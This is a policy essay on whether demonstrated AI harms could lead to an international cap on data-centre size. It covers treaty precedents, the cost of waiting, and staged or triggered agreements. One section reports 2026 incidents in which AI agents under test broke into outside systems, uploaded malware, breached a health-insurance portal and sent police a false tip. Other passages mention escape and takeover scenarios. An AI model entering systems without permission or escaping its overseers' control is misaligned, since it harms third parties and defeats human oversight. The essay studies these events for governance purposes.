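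Governments first agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had proved that the chemicals caused the ozone hole. After scientists proved it, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely. Commitments grew stronger as the evidence did, which is good support for the argument that demonstrated harms make a later cap more legitimate. But agreement was also unusually easy because a few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. It expected to have substitutes ready within about five years.

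Climate change is the best-known case of clear harm without an effective limit. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, contrasts it with the Montreal Protocol, which he calls "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history". Scientists broadly agree about the causes of global warming, and almost every country has signed the 2015 Paris Agreement. But the agreement lets each country set its own target, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Fossil fuels have far more producers than CFCs did, and their substitutes were expensive for a long time.

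| Agreement | Harm | Delay | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout, obvious from 1954 | Nine years | Nuclear tests, except underground |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl explosion, 1986 | Five months | Nothing |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Two years | Production and use of CFCs |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Global warming, clear by the 1990s | About 20 years | Nothing binding |

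The fastest of these agreements set no limits. The two that did, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, still let the parties get most of what they wanted through underground tests or substitute chemicals. A facility cap has the same advantage, because companies could build more sites of a legal size. Like the Montreal Protocol, it would also bind only a few large owners. The big difference from AI is that no government thought its national security depended on CFCs.

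### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four. The company was testing its Claude models' hacking abilities and had told them they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

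Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. Google's model entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

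The direct harm was small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the effects of the Medicare breach minor, but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". In another case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam. These incidents are therefore a test of what minor harms can lead governments to do, and they provide little evidence of how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed people.

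Americans were worried about AI by the autumn. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

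It is hard to know how much of this concern came from the incidents. The Pew Research Center had already found in 2023 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. A forecast also contributed to the alarm of September 2026. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company heads' calls for a slowdown followed, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. So a forecast can get attention, but this one did not win over either government. President Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

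Opinion also varies between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia more excited about AI and people in North America and Europe more nervous. A cap would need support in all three regions.

### What the responses limited

The companies changed how they train and test models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behavior. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

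State laws require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

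These laws are weak evidence that harms lead to regulation, because most of them came before the harms. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins.

The federal response came later and was more clearly about the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The White House Accord, signed at the end of September, added voluntary promises about controls and auditing.

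These responses all concerned how companies train, test and supervise their models, or what they tell the public and the government, and none limited the size of an AI site. OpenAI's pauses came closest, because they briefly stopped some uses of its computing capacity, though without reducing that capacity. The local moratoria do restrict construction, but mostly because of worries about water, electricity and land.

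In the rules of 2026, as in the Chernobyl conventions, governments turned first to prompt reporting, which costs little and which almost nobody opposes in principle. Reporting rules could still help a later cap by revealing harms that companies would prefer to hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer but kept marketing them for decades. An AI company that expected an incident to lead to a cap on its largest campus would have a similar reason to keep quiet. The Australian government learned of the June Medicare breach only in September.

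### Whether a harm would point to large sites

An AI accident supports a facility cap only if large sites contributed to it. One test is whether the accident would still have happened if every site had been below the cap.

The incidents of 2026 probably would have happened even under a cap on facility size. Their immediate causes were internet access, badly configured tests and reckless models. The false tip in Philadelphia came from Claude Haiku 4.5, part of Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. Most caps would have allowed even very large models. Even a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete, within weeks, the largest training run that *Keep the Future Human* would allow.

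The link between harm and the site is even less clear in cases of deliberate misuse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. After such an incident, a government's obvious response is to punish the culprit and demand better safeguards. According to the paper, it can also be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer.

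In some cases nobody may know that AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of which accidents might lead to effective limits, considers a pandemic that someone started with AI's help. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Investigators might find the evidence in an AI company's records, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to share them.

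Some harms would make a much better case for a cap. One would be dangerous behavior that appeared only in models trained with enormous amounts of computation. Another would be a system that escaped its owner's control while using most of a giant campus, for example to improve itself. Even then, governments might prefer to limit training. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, countries shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy, then agree to restrict the size of new training runs but not the size of data centers.

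A cap adopted after a harm could also lose support if it worked, because companies would say that the danger had passed once accidents stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a quiet period under restrictions is poor evidence that AI would be safe without them. Governments would have to explain this to voters who could see the cap's drawbacks but not the accidents it had prevented.

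### If the first serious harm is irreversible

Waiting for a harm works only if people survive it and can still act afterwards. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. A survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Governments might then conclude that the remedy was better safeguards for weak systems, or even smarter AI.

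The chance that a cap comes in time depends on how often lesser harms happen and how well governments respond to them. Suppose there are m lesser harms a year, each with a probability r of leading to an effective cap, and irreversible disasters happen at a rate of d a year. If these rates stay constant, then

chance that the cap comes first = rm/(rm + d)

If there is one lesser harm a year, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to a cap, and the disaster rate is 1 percent a year, the cap comes before a disaster 83 percent of the time. With a disaster rate of 5 percent, that falls to 50 percent. With a disaster rate of 1 percent but only a 0.5 percent chance that each lesser harm leads to a cap, it is 33 percent.

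The formula also shows why larger campuses might not help. If growth doubled the rates of both lesser harms and disasters, the chance of getting a cap in time would stay the same. It would rise only if the rate of lesser harms grew proportionally more than the rate of disasters, or if governments responded better to lesser harms. Nothing in 2026 suggests that minor incidents are likely to lead to a facility cap, though a serious incident might lead to one.

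### Alarm that fades or feeds a race

A harm can frighten people without changing policy for long, partly because people get used to small incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that a useful warning has to be sudden, surprising and frightening. It also has to come early enough, and people have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result. The incidents of 2026 meet some of these conditions, since they came early and the companies themselves blamed their models. But few people felt any effects, and each new disclosure was less surprising than the last.

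Even an enormous harm may not be enough to bring about restrictions. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, by the same analysis, and some experts suspected that it had leaked from a laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that in August 2025 scientists could still do research that makes viruses more dangerous, with few restrictions in most of the world. A ban would have affected few researchers. The issue may now be harder to resolve because it has become so political.

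Fear can also make countries compete harder. After hackers used Claude in a cyberattack in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities were crucial for defense. If an enemy carried out such an attack, a government would have even more reason to want better AI of its own. Atomic weapons are a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left no doubt about the harm, but the talks failed and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

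*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another scholar's argument that AI is in a worse position than nuclear weapons were, because there is no consensus about its dangers like the one after Hiroshima. But agreement about the danger was not enough in 1946, because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would gain from the deal. A visible AI disaster would not remove that fear between Washington and Beijing.

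### Whether lesser harms could be enough

The best reply to these objections is that lesser harms may come first and be enough. *Warning shots*, an essay published in 2026 on the blog The Real AI, argues that the main problem is inattention, which minor incidents and public statements by experts can help reduce. The writer says that concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, though there has been no catastrophe.

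The essay also argues that AI, unlike most dangers politicians have ignored until people died, threatens the politicians too, and that once they understand this, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. A reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only after something vivid happens, though realistic fiction might be vivid enough.

Some evidence supports the essay's view. Fear of catastrophic risks helped put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress cited models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties when it called for the two countries to create more time for safety work. The resulting dialogue on AI risks was modest, but it came after incidents that had hurt almost nobody.

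A cap is much more ambitious than a dialogue, so it would probably take a worse incident, or several. The incident would also need to harm people in both countries, or at least convince both governments that they could be next. Having proposals ready beforehand would also help. American negotiators first proposed a limited test ban in 1959, four years before Khrushchev accepted one, and the IAEA's guidelines existed before Chernobyl. Elmore (2025) writes in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone", and criticizes AI safety supporters who simply hope that a disaster will persuade people for them.

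Governments could prepare for a facility cap by improving the incident reports they already require. A useful report would give the computation used to train the model involved, the size of the site running it and how much of that site it was using. If the worst incidents kept involving the largest sites, supporters of a cap would have the evidence they now lack. Otherwise, governments would have good reason to limit something else.

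## What waiting costs, and agreements signed early to take effect later

Governments that hold out for a serious incident will end up negotiating over larger sites and better AI methods than today's.

### MIRI's case against waiting

In their treaty draft for MIRI, Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause, mainly because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They say states should therefore set cautious limits well beforehand. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares carrying on to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

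They also expect control to get harder as chips spread to more places. Large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they see how much power advanced AI could bring.

The other reason is that before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training, but afterwards they also have to control its use. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window*, a fuller version of MIRI's argument, that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

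Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers company influence and states' refusal to allow inspections reversible, but better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. So waiting might remove some political obstacles to a cap, but it can't undo the technical changes that make a cap less useful.

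A facility cap could make a dangerous model harder to train, but it would not stop someone from running the model on a few chips once it was trained. The cap would therefore have to come early to be of much use.

### What two years would cost

If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eleven times as large (2^(24/7)) in two years. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's trend, the factor could be anywhere from 5 to 26.

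The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. By Epoch AI's latest figures, the largest site will have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Stargate New Mexico, the largest projected for the end of 2028, will have 5.1 million, only 3.4 times as much. A company could still start a bigger site in time to finish by then. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth, because bigger projects take longer and investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one.

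AI methods improve too. Scher and colleagues take a threefold yearly improvement from a 2024 study, and at that rate a fixed cap would permit nine times as much effective computation after two years. Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even higher rate, which would halve the computation needed for a given capability every two months.

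The table shows the effect of these rates after two years. The third column gives the size of site that could then do what a site of 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do today. The last column shows how much states would have to shrink a site of 5.1 million H100-equivalents to reach that size.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What a fixed cap permits after two years | Site that matches today's largest | Cut needed |
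|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 times as much | 375,000 | 93% |
| Threefold | 9 times as much | 167,000 | 97% |
| Tenfold | 100 times as much | 15,000 | 99.7% |
| Fiftyfold | 2,500 times as much | 600 | 99.99% |

It is hard to imagine any government agreeing to a cut of 97 percent, let alone 99.7 percent. But most of that cut would offset better methods, which would also come under a cap signed today. If methods improve tenfold a year, sites frozen at their current size could do 100 times as much by the end of 2028. Waiting adds only the growth of the sites, by a factor of between 3.4 and 11. That growth is equivalent to about six to twelve months of better methods at the tenfold rate, or one to two years at the threefold rate.

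Delaying a cap would do more harm if the cap also slowed the improvement of methods, and it might. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured gains may come from companies using more computation rather than from steady new ideas. Some methods help more at larger scales. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Gains of this kind would stop growing if training runs did.

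I shouldn't rely heavily on this finding, because it extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs it describes.

Ho also thinks that much of the progress may come from better training data, which doesn't depend on the size of a site in the same way. A lot of research also needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that companies could have developed about half of the innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. No cap on facility size would restrict that work, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

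### Why a bigger site doesn't always mean a bigger model

The size of a site limits how fast its owner can compute, but the owner decides how much computation goes into any one model. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The record size for a single site rose by half between the two releases.

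Training computation can also grow faster than site size, because companies can train for longer, link several sites or give training a larger share of their chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computation behind the largest models at about fivefold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for the largest site. Under a freeze, a company that had trained one model on a third of a site for two months could still use nine times as much computation on the next by training on the whole site for six months. A freeze signed today might therefore take a few years to constrain the largest training runs.

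### The case for waiting

Waiting lets governments learn whether they need a cap at all. Suppose there is a probability p that AI is dangerous enough to need one. The cap would then be worth B, and otherwise it would cost C in lost benefits. If governments wait until they know, they avoid an unnecessary cap, but there is a probability q that they will be too late. Signing now is better on average if

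q > (1 − p)C/(pB)

If p is 10 percent and B is 100 times C, signing now is better as long as waiting has more than a 9 percent chance of making the cap impossible. If B is only ten times C, that chance has to exceed 90 percent. So the case for hurrying is much stronger for a treaty that would reliably prevent a disaster than for a facility cap, which doesn't limit research or total computing capacity. The formula's assumption that governments eventually find out the truth favors waiting. Barnett doubts that they would recognize a point of no return until they had passed it.

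An early cap might also be set at the wrong level. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to regulate training runs and find starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Most proposals would revise the number regularly, and one would do so every couple of months. Frequent changes would be awkward for a facility cap, because a campus takes about two years to build and the company needs to know the limit throughout.

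Some people who want to slow AI development think an early stop would come at the wrong time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pauses don't maximize the time people have when AI capabilities are most critical. Extra time is worth more then, because the risk is higher and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shares this concern. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which might spread development over a decade. MIRI would presumably reply that nobody can wait until the last safe moment to act without knowing when that moment is.

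An early treaty could also break down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services could hold outsiders back. That is plausible while so few companies make the chips, but Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate on enforcement for years.

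Governments can also use the wait to prepare. Barnett recommends that they locate existing chips, require tamper-resistant location trackers on new ones, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and exchange information with rivals about where major data centers are. He thinks these steps would cost fairly little, and none of them would halt AI development. They would lower q in the formula, but sites would keep growing.

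### An agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with much easier steps. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering the hardware and the location and capacity of data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance before the limits took effect.

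A facility cap could follow the same path, and the early steps would suit it well because the yearly reports would already contain most of the information a cap needs. The two governments would not have to start with a binding limit, which neither trusts the other enough to do. The US-China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 are roughly the kind of measure needed in the early stages, though far less detailed.

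Growth remains an obstacle because the path has no dates and doesn't limit the size of a site until the fourth stage. If the first three stages took four years and the largest site grew only as fast as current construction plans imply, it would be more than eleven times its present size by the time a cap applied. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a provisional ceiling, perhaps twice the size of the largest site, but that would require some of the trust the stages are supposed to build.

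### A limit with a trigger

States could instead agree now on a limit that takes effect only after a defined event. Scholefield and colleagues propose such a treaty for AI models. Developers that use more than a set amount of computation for training would face audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. For a facility cap, the trigger might be a finding by the same institutes or an accident of a certain severity.

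With a trigger, governments don't need to agree today on how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks the trigger will never be met gives up little by signing. A trigger would also weaken owners' complaints about lost investment, if the treaty stated the cap's size from the start. Anyone who built a larger site after that would know they might have to shrink it, and lenders would charge them for the risk.

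It is hard to choose the event that would bring such an agreement into effect. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter the result considerably. They cite an argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. A randomized trial of whether beginners could make one with AI help would be more convincing, but it would take time, and governments would still have to accept the result.

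By MIRI's reasoning, a trigger based on dangerous abilities also comes late, because the model that sets it off already exists. States could instead choose an earlier event that is easier to measure, such as the first site to reach 3 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders could check that fairly well, though it is a poor measure of danger. Or states could choose a date. A cap that took effect in 2030 would give owners three years to plan, and nobody could dispute whether the trigger had been met. But it would also allow three more years of growth, and governments could lose interest before then.

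### A cap that falls as chips retire

A cap could start at the size of the largest site and fall as that site's chips wear out. If chips last five years and the owner bought them at an even pace, the cap would fall by a fifth of its original level each year. Owners would never have to remove a working chip. That would eliminate most of the stranded capacity that makes a rollback expensive, though their buildings and power connections would gradually become useless.

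Owners retire chips much more slowly than methods improve. After two years the site would have 60 percent of its original capacity. If methods improved threefold a year, it could do 5.4 times as much as at signing, compared with nine times under a fixed cap. If they improved tenfold a year, it could do 60 times as much, compared with 100 times under a fixed cap. To cancel out the improvement, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year at the threefold rate and by 90 percent a year at the tenfold rate, so owners would have to scrap nearly new chips.

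MIRI's own draft has the same problem with small clusters. It allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but even at the threefold annual rate, that limit would have to fall below two within two years to prevent the same capabilities.

A falling cap would also leave the rivalry between the United States and China unresolved. If a uniform cap started at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and fell by 300,000 a year, the largest American sites would have to shrink for more than four years before Huawei's Horinger campus, at its projected 2028 size, had to shrink at all.

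In return, a falling cap would make it somewhat harder to abandon the treaty quickly. Scher and colleagues note that if states decommissioned their chips and the supply chain that produces them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. A facility cap would provide only a small part of this benefit, because it would leave chip factories and smaller sites running.

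### When a limit should end

States may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveys eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the risk, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed time limit is easy to check and has good precedents, but the risk may be just as high when it expires. Progress in safety research tracks the risk much better, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether there had been enough.

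Finke's recommendation combines the two. The limit would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. MIRI's far stricter draft has no end date and requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

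Finke is writing about a limit on training, but a five-year term would also suit a facility cap. A government unsure about the danger would not have to fear giving up growth forever, and the term is short enough for a company to treat the cap as a delay. But a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse to agree to any conditions. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen subset of members could be enough, which would prevent small states, but not the United States or China, from blocking a deal.

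Developers who expected the limit to expire could also prepare land and power supplies while it was in force, as they could during a building freeze. AI methods would keep improving too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could lead to sudden bursts of progress once large training runs resume. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years one chip could do the work of 243 chips using today's methods. Raising the cap in small steps, as Finke envisages, would at least spread out the growth in hardware.

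### Limiting what companies do with their chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a plan that would not close any sites. AI companies would record what all their chips are doing, sort the work into categories and publish the shares, with an independent auditor checking them. They would then move computing away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's illustrative example, such research takes 64 percent of a company's computing before the change, and serving customers takes 19 percent.

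They estimate that a 15 percent limit on this research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

Money already invested is less of an obstacle to this proposal than to any kind of cap, because companies could rent out or sell the computing they no longer used for research. The proposal also threatens national leads less. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing capacity, and reallocation would not reduce that. Because the proposal restricts experiments as well as training runs, it also slows the improvement of methods, which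 a facility cap mostly does not do.

Checking it would be much harder than checking a site's size, because the auditor has to know what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean concede that research on capabilities is hard to separate from other work. The fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* says the basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, and suggests that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company could also reverse the change very quickly, because the chips would still be there.

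AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges another weakness of a fixed share, which is that most of the time it gains comes while AI is still relatively weak. Growth in total capacity would also erode the limit. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total capacity doubled every seven months, as the largest site's has, the company would regain its original amount of research computing in about 15 months. A freeze on the size of sites would slow that recovery only if it also slowed the growth of total capacity, and companies could keep that growth going by building more sites of the permitted size.
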